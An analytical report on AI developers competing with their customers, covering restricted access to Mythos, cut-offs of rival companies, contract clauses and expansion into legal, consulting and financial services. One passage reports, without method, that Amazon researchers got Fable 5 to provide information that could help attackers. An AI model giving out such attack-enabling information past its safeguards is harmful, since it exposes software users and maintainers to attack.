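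Anthropic's reason was security. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. An immediate public release could have helped attackers find such flaws before anyone fixed them.

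This reason is credible because the software's maintainers have fixed both flaws. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Restricting access to a model can distort competition even when there is a good reason for it. Besanson measures this effect using τ, the gap in ability between the restricted and public models, and κ, the share of paying customers without access. The supplier gains from the restriction only if both are above zero. For Mythos in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95.

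Besanson argues that such an advantage lasts until the developer releases the model, and that ordinary competition doesn't erode it. That seems too strong, because another developer can train an equally good model. Anthropic itself expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic's choice of partners fits its security explanation better than a plan to exclude competitors. The partners include Google and Microsoft, which compete with it directly. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it chose those whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But that test also favours large, established companies, and a start-up with a promising security product and few customers would not meet it.

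Some critics worried more about power than about competition. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. Martin Casado, an investor who sits on Cursor's board, predicted in April that AI developers would eventually keep the best models to themselves and release only smaller versions to everyone else.

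So far, Casado's prediction looks wrong for most kinds of work. About two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scores 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. A law firm or design company that can't get Mythos probably loses very little.

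A security company might lose much more. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2. A competitor that wants to use the same model must pass Anthropic's vetting, which has offered three levels of access since October. This gives Anthropic an obvious conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has turned anyone away for commercial reasons.

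Governments can also cut off access. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to a US order that barred only foreigners from using them. *Trump's feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a report that the order followed conversations between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information that could help attackers. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, replied that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. An application company that relied only on Fable would have lost its model because of a dispute it wasn't involved in.

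### Companies that lost access

Developers have cut off rivals' access to their models, or threatened to, at least four times. The cases come mainly from Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* and OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

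| Date | Supplier | Customer | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, a coding application | OpenAI was expected to buy it |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | It had used Claude to test GPT-5 against its own models |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI, through Cursor | Ban on using Claude to build competing products |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor | Doubts that its new owner, SpaceX, would obey OpenAI's terms |

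In every case, the customer was a rival model developer, or was owned or expected to be owned by one. These cases are good evidence that developers will refuse to supply each other, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would cut off an independent legal or design company.

Anthropic's decision to cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude comes closest to a developer using control of its model against a company that depends on it. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Brookings points out that Anthropic was also about to promote Claude Code to the programmers Windsurf served. Either motive would explain the decision.

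Losing access to a model can hurt even a large company. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that losing Claude would make them less productive but would also force them to develop their own coding products.

OpenAI let Cursor keep using its existing models until 12 November, the longest notice their contract allowed, but refused to supply future ones. It cited earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports.

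OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access on the day of the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that covers even its most advanced model, Astra. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the agreement includes stronger protections, but neither company has explained what they are, and OpenAI hasn't said why it changed its mind.

### Contract terms

In March 2026, Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by Brookings, barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without Anthropic's approval. The terms Brookings quotes from Google and OpenAI were narrower and prohibited only developing competing models.

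Anthropic's wording could cover many of its own customers because it sells coding, legal and financial products. Brookings argues that Anthropic could use this wording against Cursor or a legal application whenever it chose. Anthropic has not done so with Cursor, one of its largest competitors in coding. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power for Claude when OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor.

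A contract clause can affect what customers build even if the model developer never enforces it. An investor may hesitate to fund a legal application if the developer could end the contract as soon as the two products overlap. American law often permits a developer to refuse service for this reason.

### Hidden limits, competing products and lower prices

Anthropic has admitted to giving some customers weaker service without telling them. At its launch in June 2026, the company's Fable 5 model gave poorer answers to some questions about building AI. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like Microsoft's* reports that after customers objected, Anthropic agreed to notify them.

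*“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, a Chinese retelling of a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that Anthropic apologised but kept refusing the requests it flagged, saying it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from creating serious security risks. Some developers suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep its best technology for its own products and would eventually limit ordinary application features too. The service did get weaker, but that motive is unconfirmed.

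The evidence in another case is weaker still. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, programmers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse. Some guessed that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos, but the company denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that ordinary capacity limits or changes in what users asked for could also explain the complaints.

The Decoder relays a report that Anthropic asked the design company Figma and its competitor Canva to be launch partners for a tool called Claude Design. Just before the launch, Anthropic added features that made the tool compete directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic had not been consistently candid. Anthropic may have treated a partner badly, but nothing in the report suggests that it cut off Figma's access or copied its confidential work.

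Developers can also charge application companies more for a model than they charge users of their own products. Storyboard18 reports that some outside tools imitated Claude Code to get its lower rates for Claude, and that Anthropic blocked them. Anthropic's engineers said users had been bypassing the company's pricing and security systems.

Suppose a programmer's monthly work would cost $500 at API prices, but an AI developer sells its own coding tool for $200 a month. A competitor that pays API prices can't match $200 without losing money on that customer, even if its software costs nothing to write. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The lower price may also be an ordinary bulk discount, profitable because most subscribers use much less than they pay for. To tell the difference, a regulator could check whether the tool would still make a profit if the developer had to pay API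 prices for all its subscribers' use.

### Customers' data and know-how

Many companies fear that a developer will learn their business and then enter it. Semafor reported in July 2026 that Syed Mohiuddin, an executive at Anthropic, was asked why customers should trust the company not to steal their business. He called the question fair, since Anthropic both builds models and sells applications. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said customers were "livid" at paying for tokens while handing over their intellectual property.

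Part of the worry is about the engineers whom developers send to help large customers use their models. An engineer who spends six months at a bank learns which tasks are slow, which mistakes are expensive and how much the bank would pay to avoid them.

Fable 5 added to these fears because Anthropic ended the option of storing no customer data. It now keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations and that it will not train models on them. It is also preparing a system that would monitor use on the customer's own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will not use customers' data to take business from them.

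Semafor gives no example of a developer building a product from a customer's confidential data. But a developer that promises not to train on customers' data can still learn from them in other ways. Its engineers remember what they have seen, and its billing records show which industries buy the most tokens. A customer such as a bank would find it very hard to prove that either source of information had influenced a new product.

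Mohiuddin also pointed out that Claude Code had not destroyed Cursor or its competitor Replit. Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in the year before SpaceX bought the company, according to AI Central. Independent application companies can grow while competing with their supplier, at least while demand is rising quickly.

### How using several models weakens a supplier's control

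In an extension of Besanson's model, the supplier treats rivals well until they depend on it and then gives them worse service. How much worse the service can get depends on how easily they can leave. Suppose an application company would earn $10 million next year with good service from its present supplier and $9 million with the next best model, but switching would cost $2 million. The company will stay unless worse service cuts its profit below $7 million. If its application already works with both models and switching costs only $200,000, it will leave once its profit would fall below $8.8 million.

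Cursor had prepared in this way, and only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic went to OpenAI's models when the cut-off notice arrived. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Cutting Cursor off would have done it little harm, and OpenAI stood to lose sales to Anthropic. The news site TechCrunch has suggested that OpenAI backed down partly because it wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public.

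A refusal by Anthropic would have been more serious, because Claude handles a large share of Cursor's traffic. The major suppliers could also all refuse, even without an agreement, if each decided separately that a coding company was a threat. According to Menlo Ventures figures cited by Brookings, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost 90 per cent of the business market for AI models at the end of 2025, and all three sell coding tools.

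Open-weight models are the best protection against that, since a developer can't withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. Casado estimates an 80 per cent chance that a start-up seeking money from his firm uses a Chinese one. But politics may limit this option for American companies. Two committees of the US House of Representatives have investigated the use of Chinese models, and Cursor told the committees it would consider phasing them out. The committees also proposed banning Chinese models from work on federal contracts. Under such a ban, an application company with government clients would have to rely on closed models or American open ones, which are further behind.

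## Expansion into law, consulting and other professional services

An AI developer can take business from its customers without cutting off their access to its models, by selling something closer to what those customers sell. In lease review, for example, it can sell model access to an application company, sell lawyers its own tool, send engineers to build a system inside a law firm, or review the lease itself and bill the client. With each step, the developer receives more of what the client pays, but it also needs more staff and takes on more responsibility for mistakes.

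| What the developer sells | Who reviews the lease | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A lawyer using another company's software | Claude through the API | Astra through the API |
| A tool for one profession | A lawyer using the developer's software | Claude for Legal | Astra for Law |
| Engineers' work inside a client | The client's staff, using a custom system | Venture with Blackstone and others | OpenAI Deployment Company |
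| Finished work | The developer | No legal service so far | No legal service so far |

### Tools for lawyers

Anthropic released its first legal plugins in early 2026. A plugin packages the instructions for a common job, such as checking a supplier's contract against a company's usual terms. In May, Anthropic added 12 more plugins and over 20 connectors that let Claude work with other companies' software. According to Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, lawyers were by then more engaged users of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, than people in any other knowledge profession.

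Some of the connectors link Claude to competing products, including Harvey, from the best-funded legal application company, and CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. LawNext's *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026) points out that CoCounsel runs on Claude and that Claude can now use CoCounsel as a tool. Thomson Reuters is therefore Anthropic's customer, supplier and competitor.

OpenAI followed in September with Astra for Law, which combines its Astra model with an index of American cases, statutes and regulations. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that selected law firms will get it first, and that Harvey and its Swedish rival Legora will be able to build products on it. OpenAI will then be selling the same product to lawyers and to Harvey and Legora, which compete for those lawyers as customers. Google expanded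 its legal offering in August.

Several large law firms have also built tools with OpenAI's help. Legal Cheek's *Top US law firms back OpenAI's new legal platform* (2026) describes one at Sullivan & Cromwell that compares agreements with the firm's negotiating playbooks, and another at Ropes & Gray that looks for problems in company takeovers. This may be a bigger threat to Harvey and Legora than Astra for Law itself, because a law firm that builds its own tools with a developer has less need for an application company.

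### Engineers inside clients

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a venture, a week apart, to install AI in other companies. Anthropic's partners are the investment firms Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and Hellman & Friedman. Its venture will serve mid-sized companies that lack the staff to install AI themselves. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would talk to clinicians and then build tools for their paperwork.

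The OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls and majority-owns, started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and other partners (OpenAI, 2026). Its purchase of the consulting firm Tomoro was expected to add about 150 engineers and other specialists. In July it agreed to buy another firm, Northslope, which would give it hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). A typical job starts with a study of where AI could help most. Engineers then work within the client's organization to connect OpenAI's models to its data and systems.

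This business can't grow as fast as software sales. If three engineers spend six months on each client, 150 engineers can serve 100 clients a year. The venture's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and serving them all would take those engineers more than 20 years. AI could make the engineers faster, but they would still have to learn how each client works.

The ventures could still strongly affect competition between models. OpenAI promises clients systems designed to improve with its future models, and a company that runs its daily operations on such a system would find it harder to switch to Claude. A developer might therefore accept low profits on the engineering to keep a customer for its model. The private equity firms backing the ventures also have a reason to send them business from the companies those firms own.

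### Selling tools or selling the work

Suppose a law firm charges $100 for a task and spends $5 of it on a developer's model. Most of the remaining $95 covers other costs, say $55 for staff and $20 for insurance, offices and finding clients, which leaves the firm a profit of $20. If the developer spends 15 cents running the model for each dollar of revenue, as Anthropic did to serve customers in the first half of 2026, it makes $4.25 on its $5.

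The table compares that with what the developer would make by doing the task itself. The last column assumes that the developer, as a newcomer, has to charge $10 less to attract clients and spend $8 more on insurance and sales.

| Per task | Sells the model | Does the task at the law firm's costs | Does the task as a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5.00 | $100.00 | $90.00 |
| Running the model | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
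| Staff | – | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| Insurance, offices and finding clients | – | $20.00 | $28.00 |
| Profit | $4.25 | $24.25 | $6.25 |

If the developer had the law firm's costs, it would earn nearly six times as much as it does by selling the model. As a newcomer, it would earn only $2 more per task, and it could easily lose that gain if customers responded by switching to a rival. Suppose law firms use its model for 100 tasks and the developer takes over 10 of them, gaining $20. If the firms then move five of the other 90 tasks to a rival's model, the developer loses $21.25.

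Mistakes could cost even more. If one review in 1,000 causes a loss of $20,000, the average cost is $20 per review, four times what the law firm pays for the model. A developer that sells only a tool can leave most of this risk with the lawyer who signs the advice. OpenAI tells lawyers in its guidance to check Astra for Law's answers and sources before relying on them (Mint, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US*).

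Competition between models makes selling the work more attractive relative to selling the model. Suppose it cuts the price of the model from $5 to $1.75 per task, and law firms pass the whole saving on to clients. The developer's profit falls to $3 on each task it does itself and to $1 on each task for which it sells the model. Taking over 10 tasks still gains it $20, and it can now lose up to 20 of the other 90 tasks before it is worse off. A developer whose lead is shrinking may therefore have more reason to enter its customers' industries than one that is far ahead.

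The developer's profit would be much larger if AI replaced most of the staff. If staff costs fell from $55 to $15 for the developer alone, its profit as a newcomer would rise to $46.25. But law firms that can buy the same model can make the same savings, and their clients will want a share. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have started demanding lower fees from their lawyers, according to Realtid's *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder*. To keep the $40 saving, the developer would need something its customers couldn't buy, such as a much better model that it kept to itself.

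### What a law firm has besides a model

#### Licences

Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things a business needs to earn money from a technology. In law, one of these is permission to practise. Most American states allow only lawyers to own law firms or share in legal fees, so Anthropic could not simply buy a firm in New York. Arizona dropped this restriction in 2021, and England and Wales have licensed law firms with owners who are not lawyers for more than a decade.

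Some new law firms already sell finished legal work done largely by AI. Mandal and Sinha, in *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, list Crosby, Norm Law and Garfield Law among the firms that lawyers and programmers have built together. Licensing rules have evidently not kept AI out of legal work, though they do affect who can charge for it.

#### Legal databases

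Mandal and Sinha also argue that Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer still tightly control access to court decisions and other legal sources. Their control over American case law appears to have weakened. OpenAI's index covers more than 230 million pages, and its work with the non-profit Free Law Project brings in over 99.9 per cent of published American decisions that set precedents.

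The information companies still own what their editors have added, such as practical guides and citators (tools for checking whether later courts have rejected a decision). Harvey uses LexisNexis's citator through a partnership. Thomson Reuters has trained its own model on its legal content, starting from open-source technology, so it may come to depend less on Claude.

#### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

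Law firms keep "ethical walls" between lawyers whose clients have opposing interests, and AI that can search all of a firm's files must not cross them. Latham & Watkins is helping OpenAI design controls to enforce these walls. A week before this work was announced, the firm had bought its own servers to run AI models in-house.

Conflicts of interest would be a bigger obstacle for a developer that sold legal advice than for one that sold legal software, because a software company can sell to both sides in a dispute but a law firm usually can't advise both. If half of the large companies in America were Anthropic's legal clients, it would often have to turn down work because the other side was also a client. This limits how much of the legal market any single firm could take, however good its model.

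#### Client trust

Trust can also be local. In February the Swedish Bar Association reviewed the quality of AI products and signed agreements with four suppliers, which Realtid names as Legora, Blendow Lexnova, Juno and JP Infonet. The four did not include Harvey or any frontier developer.

### Consulting, accounting and software

Consulting has fewer legal barriers than law, since anyone can call themselves a consultant. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the venture as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms. Those firms' main protection is their staff and their relationships with executives. They can also compare several developers' models for a client, while a consulting firm owned by a developer is unlikely to recommend a rival's model.

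So far the developers and the consultancies are both cooperating and competing. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in OpenAI's venture. The three firms will gain if it does well, but they may also be helping to train a competitor. Anthropic relies on partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC to serve the largest companies and aims its own venture at smaller ones.

In accounting, AI developers can enter bookkeeping and much tax work more easily than auditing. Only licensed accountants who are independent of a company can sign its audit, so a developer whose agents kept a client's books could hardly audit them too. The accounting start-up Accordance AI bases its product on a large library of tax laws, accounting standards and court decisions. A developer could probably reproduce that library more easily than it could obtain an auditor's licence.

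Software has the lowest barriers to entry of these fields. Programmers don't need a licence, and they can often tell whether code works by running it. Frontier developers also employ many programmers, so they understand the customer's job from the start.

Cursor's history shows how quickly a supplier can overtake its customer. An employee quoted in 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* said that Cursor's use of Claude had early on brought in 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives reportedly assured Cursor privately that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

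Cursor kept growing, but it was losing money on its service even before paying for research and other overheads. In January its chief executive called an urgent meeting and told staff that the company had to build its own model. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and Cursor gained access to SpaceX's large stock of AI chips. Cursor's founders became billionaires despite competition from Anthropic, but their company, which had been Anthropic's most important customer, now belongs to another model developer.

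### Harvey and Legora since the developers entered

Legal application companies have grown quickly since Anthropic entered their market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* that Harvey's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) roughly doubled between March and September to more than $400 million. Its number of customers grew from 1,300 to more than 3,000. Investors valued the company at $11 billion in March and $15.6 billion in September.

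Legora has grown even faster from a smaller base. It passed $200 million of recurring revenue in October, less than six months after reaching $100 million, according to Legal Cheek's *AI giant Legora hits $8.8 billion valuation after fresh funding round* (2026). Tech.eu's *Legora’s valuation leaps to $8.8BN as raises $550M* (2026) reports that companies' own legal departments made up over 40 per cent of its new customers in the third quarter. A year earlier they were a small fraction of its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI also want these departments as customers.

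These figures are strong evidence that a developer's entry does not immediately destroy the specialists, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Astra for Law had been on sale for only about a month when Legora announced its results, and both companies might have grown faster without the competition. Revenue is also a poor guide to profit, as Cursor's losses show.

Harvey's revenue per customer fell by about 13 per cent, from about $154,000 in March to $133,000 in September, which may be an early sign of pressure on prices. The most likely explanation is that many of its new customers are smaller, but discounts would have the same effect.

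### How good are general tools?

In December 2025, the consultancy BCG surveyed 300 professionals in finance, law, and tax and accounting who used AI at work, and compared the results with a survey from a year earlier. It asked about general tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and specialised tools from information companies. In 2024, the specialised tools led by 24 percentage points, measured by how much human rework their output needed. In 2025, the general tools led by 9 points on output that needed no rework. The two kinds were nearly equal on accuracy and completeness, though specialised tools did comparatively better among lawyers.

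The change is large enough that general tools have probably improved a lot. But people tended to use them for easier jobs, such as emails and summaries, which would need less correction. If BCG surveyed about 100 people in each profession, chance alone could move a percentage for lawyers by about 10 points in either direction. BCG also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice and the information companies it wrote the article for are more likely to buy it if they feel threatened. The specialised tools in its survey came from those companies rather than from start-ups such as Harvey.

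OpenAI's own test of Astra for Law is a more direct comparison because the underlying model stayed the same. On 200 questions about American law written by the testing company Vals AI, the ordinary Astra model with web search got 38.7 per cent right. Adding a legal index and specialised instructions, as Astra for Law does, raised the score to 54 per cent, or about 31 more correct answers. This supports the specialists' claim that a good model is not enough, but it also shows that a developer can build the additional tools itself.

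A model that gets 46 per cent of the questions wrong is far from good enough to give unsupervised advice. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes current models as very useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision, and raises the question of when a quick check by that lawyer will be enough. Until then, a developer that sold finished legal work would still have to pay for a lot of lawyers' time.

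### What share prices can't tell

Anthropic's first legal plugins set off a fall in software companies' shares. Investors were calmer when Anthropic announced more products on 24 February with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp as partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026). Few customers could have changed suppliers in the weeks between the announcements, so the share prices mostly reflected investors' guesses about the future.

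A fairly small change in those guesses can also cause a sharp fall. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if AI developers leave it alone and $50 if they take half its business. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of the second outcome from 10 to 30 per cent, the share price drops by more than a tenth, from $95 to $85. They would still think the company will probably keep its business. Even if it does lose profits, the money might go to its clients through lower prices rather than to Anthropic.

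### The case for the developers

The developers' best chance may be to become the place where lawyers start their work. Claude already works inside Word and Outlook. If a lawyer asks Claude to review a lease and Claude calls on Harvey only when it needs to, Anthropic controls the customer relationship. It could then replace Harvey with another tool or its own, and the lawyer might not notice. Anthropic's lawyer Mark Pike describes its approach to other legal software companies as "a better together story" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*. That could change once Claude can do what those companies' products do.

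Developers can also give away what some specialists sell. For example, Anthropic lets anyone download its legal plugins, which contain ready-made workflows. Mandal and Sinha rank such workflows as an application company's weakest protection because competitors can copy them.

### The case for the specialists

Specialist legal AI companies can use whichever model is best or cheapest. Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it well, and built its own legal model, Tenet, on the open-weight Kimi K3. Anthropic's legal tools run on Claude even when a rival's model is better. The lead passes between developers every few months, so many law firms would reasonably prefer a supplier that can switch models for them.

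Mandal and Sinha think that compliance features, private data and professional judgement built into a product protect it from competitors better than workflows or connections to other software do. This is plausible, though they support their ranking with examples and don't compare companies that survived with companies that failed. They accept that a well-funded rival could eventually match Harvey's connections to law firms' document systems. Anthropic has already released connectors for two of the main systems, iManage and NetDocuments.

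The market for legal tools is also small by the developers' standards. Harvey and Legora together have a little over $600 million of recurring revenue, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual rate of $68 billion. Even if Anthropic won all of it, its revenue would still be far short of what its bankers forecast for 2030. Anthropic might gain more by having its engineers work on other products. But a developer that wanted law to add substantially to its revenue would have to compete for lawyers' fees, which are far larger than law firms' software budgets.

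The specialists may face the same choice. *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate* (Lerner, 2026) reports that Harvey still charges for each user. BCG warns that revenue from per-user pricing could shrink if AI leaves fewer people using the software. If a firm with 1,000 lawyers needed only 700, Harvey would lose 30 per cent of the fees that firm pays it, even if its product was doing more of the work. Harvey could charge for each completed task instead, but the closer it came to selling finished legal work, the more it would compete with its own law firm customers.

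## Expansion into finance

Banks and investment firms are already among AI developers' largest customers. Financial services is Anthropic's second-largest industry by business revenue, after technology, according to company slides cited by TechRound. A developer can sell these firms software, offer financial services to consumers itself, or invest its own money.

| Route | Available in 2026 | Only planned | Conjecture |
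|---|---|---|---|
| Software for banks and investors | Anthropic's finance agents; ChatGPT for Financial Services | OpenAI tools for more kinds of financial work | A developer replaces most specialist suppliers |
| Services for consumers | Account tracking and a wallet in ChatGPT; X Money | Credit card applications and tax help in ChatGPT | A developer becomes many people's main bank |
| Trading with its own money | No known business | Nothing | A private model earns more by trading than by serving customers |

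### Software for banks and investors

Anthropic released ten finance agents on 5 May 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes them as templates that firms can adapt. Five do research and client work, and the other five handle operations such as reconciling accounts and checking the identity of new customers. The pitch agent can turn a banker's list of takeover targets into a comparison in Excel, a draft presentation and a covering note. Agents can also run overnight across many deals.

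In testimonials that Anthropic chose, the investment firm Carlyle says it uses Claude in everything from investing to operations, and the hedge fund Walleye Capital says all 400 of its people use Claude Code. These testimonials describe Claude in general, not Anthropic's ten new agents. Anthropic says people approve the agents' work before it reaches a client, which seems necessary because Claude Opus 4.7, the model it recommended for the agents, scored 64.37 per cent on a Vals AI test of financial tasks.

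OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services in September, after designing it with the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), the product includes licensed data on public and private companies, which OpenAI stores on its own systems so that bankers can trace each figure to its source. The first version is for investment banking and equity research. Forlini's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes it will be "the one product" large banks need. Banks must get OpenAI's approval before buying it.

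The start-up Rogo already sells similar software to firms such as Jefferies and Lazard, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Its chief executive, Gabe Stengel, said in Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026) that much of the work lies outside the model and that the AI developers don't understand investment banking. Rogo has dozens of bankers working with its customers. One user said that even if OpenAI released a better product, Rogo was already part of employees' routines.

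That probably protects Rogo only for a while. OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers in 2025 to train its financial products, and its new product can fill in a bank's own templates. A bank could run it alongside Rogo for a month and compare the results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) reports that providers such as PitchBook and Daloopa supply both developers and start-ups, so neither has much of an advantage in data.

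A financial firm's own judgement is hard for an AI developer to copy. The hedge fund Bridgewater worked with the start-up Thinking Machines Lab to train an open-weight model to sort financial documents as its investors would. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the model was right 84.7 per cent of the time, against 78.2 per cent for the best frontier model tested, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Both companies had an interest in that result, and frontier developers have since released better models. But the training examples came from Bridgewater's investors, who could barely explain their reasoning, so a developer would struggle to get the same knowledge elsewhere.

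### Services for consumers

More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other money matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Since June, Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to link accounts from any of more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read their balances, spending and debts but cannot move their money. OpenAI also plans to let users apply for credit cards and book tax experts through the software company Intuit.

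OpenAI's first attempt at payments, Instant Checkout, failed. It charged merchants a 4 per cent fee, which would have brought in $4.8 billion a year if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had spent $100 a year through it. But retailers balked at the fee, few people used the service, and OpenAI closed it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

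In November OpenAI tried again with a wallet for AI agents, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents never see the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Only American Pro subscribers can use it at first. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes no cut yet and that some merchants ban agents.

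Elon Musk's companies have moved closer to banking. X, the social network in the same group as xAI, launched X Money in July with a debit card and 6 per cent interest. ABC News' *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026) reports that customers need an X subscription costing at least $8 a month to earn that rate, so the interest covers the subscription only on deposits of $1,600 or more. A month later, the payments company MoonPay added cryptocurrency purchases to Grok (Grigera Naón, 2026).

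### Licences, capital and responsibility

X Money offers services from Cross River Bank under its own brand rather than becoming a bank itself, because a bank charter is slow and expensive to get. Even without a charter, X needs permission from individual states to move money. It had 40 state licences by April, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), but PaymentsJournal reported that it still lacked licences in New York and Massachusetts.

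A national trust bank charter could replace many of those state licences. Vixio's *Bank Charters Disrupting Money Transmitter Licenses and the US Financial Services Market* (2026) notes several recent approvals, but experience in payments doesn't guarantee approval. *Bank Charter Denial Offers Road Map For Stablecoin Issuers* (Grigorian, Kennedy and Hill, 2026) reports that in July a federal regulator refused a charter to Wise, a global payments company, over its management and its controls against money laundering.

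Buying an ordinary bank would not easily get around this, because American law generally limits a company that controls such a bank to financial business. Personal investment advice and brokerage have their own registration rules. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT doesn't replace professional advice.

Lending also takes a lot of capital. If shareholders' money had to cover 10 per cent of a bank's loans, the bank would need $10 billion to lend $100 billion. Anthropic has more cash than that but needs much of it for computing contracts. An established bank can fund the rest of its loans with deposits that often pay little interest. X Money offers 6 per cent to attract deposits and spreads eligible balances across as many as 40 partner banks.

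Someone must also pay for mistakes. Quartz (2026) reports that banks worry about who would be responsible for fraud if an agent used a customer's account. If one $100 purchase in 500 went wrong and nobody could recover the money, the average loss would be 20 cents per purchase. A 4 per cent fee would easily cover that, but a free service would have no fee income to cover it. OpenAI has left much of the work on fraud and disputes to Visa.

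### Could a developer earn more by trading?

When a developer sells access to a model, its customers keep part of the gain. If it instead used a better private model to trade in financial markets, it could keep all of the profit. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed a broader version of this idea in 2019. *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)* (Levine, 2025) summarises his proposal as building a superintelligence, asking it how to make money and doing that.

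One obstacle is that a large buyer pushes up the price it pays. Researchers find that this price impact roughly follows a square-root law:

I = c × σ × √(Q/V)

I is the percentage rise in the price, σ is the share's usual daily movement, Q is the amount bought and V is the total amount traded in a day. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated c to be between 0.63 and 0.77 for Apple's shares. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) found the same pattern on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

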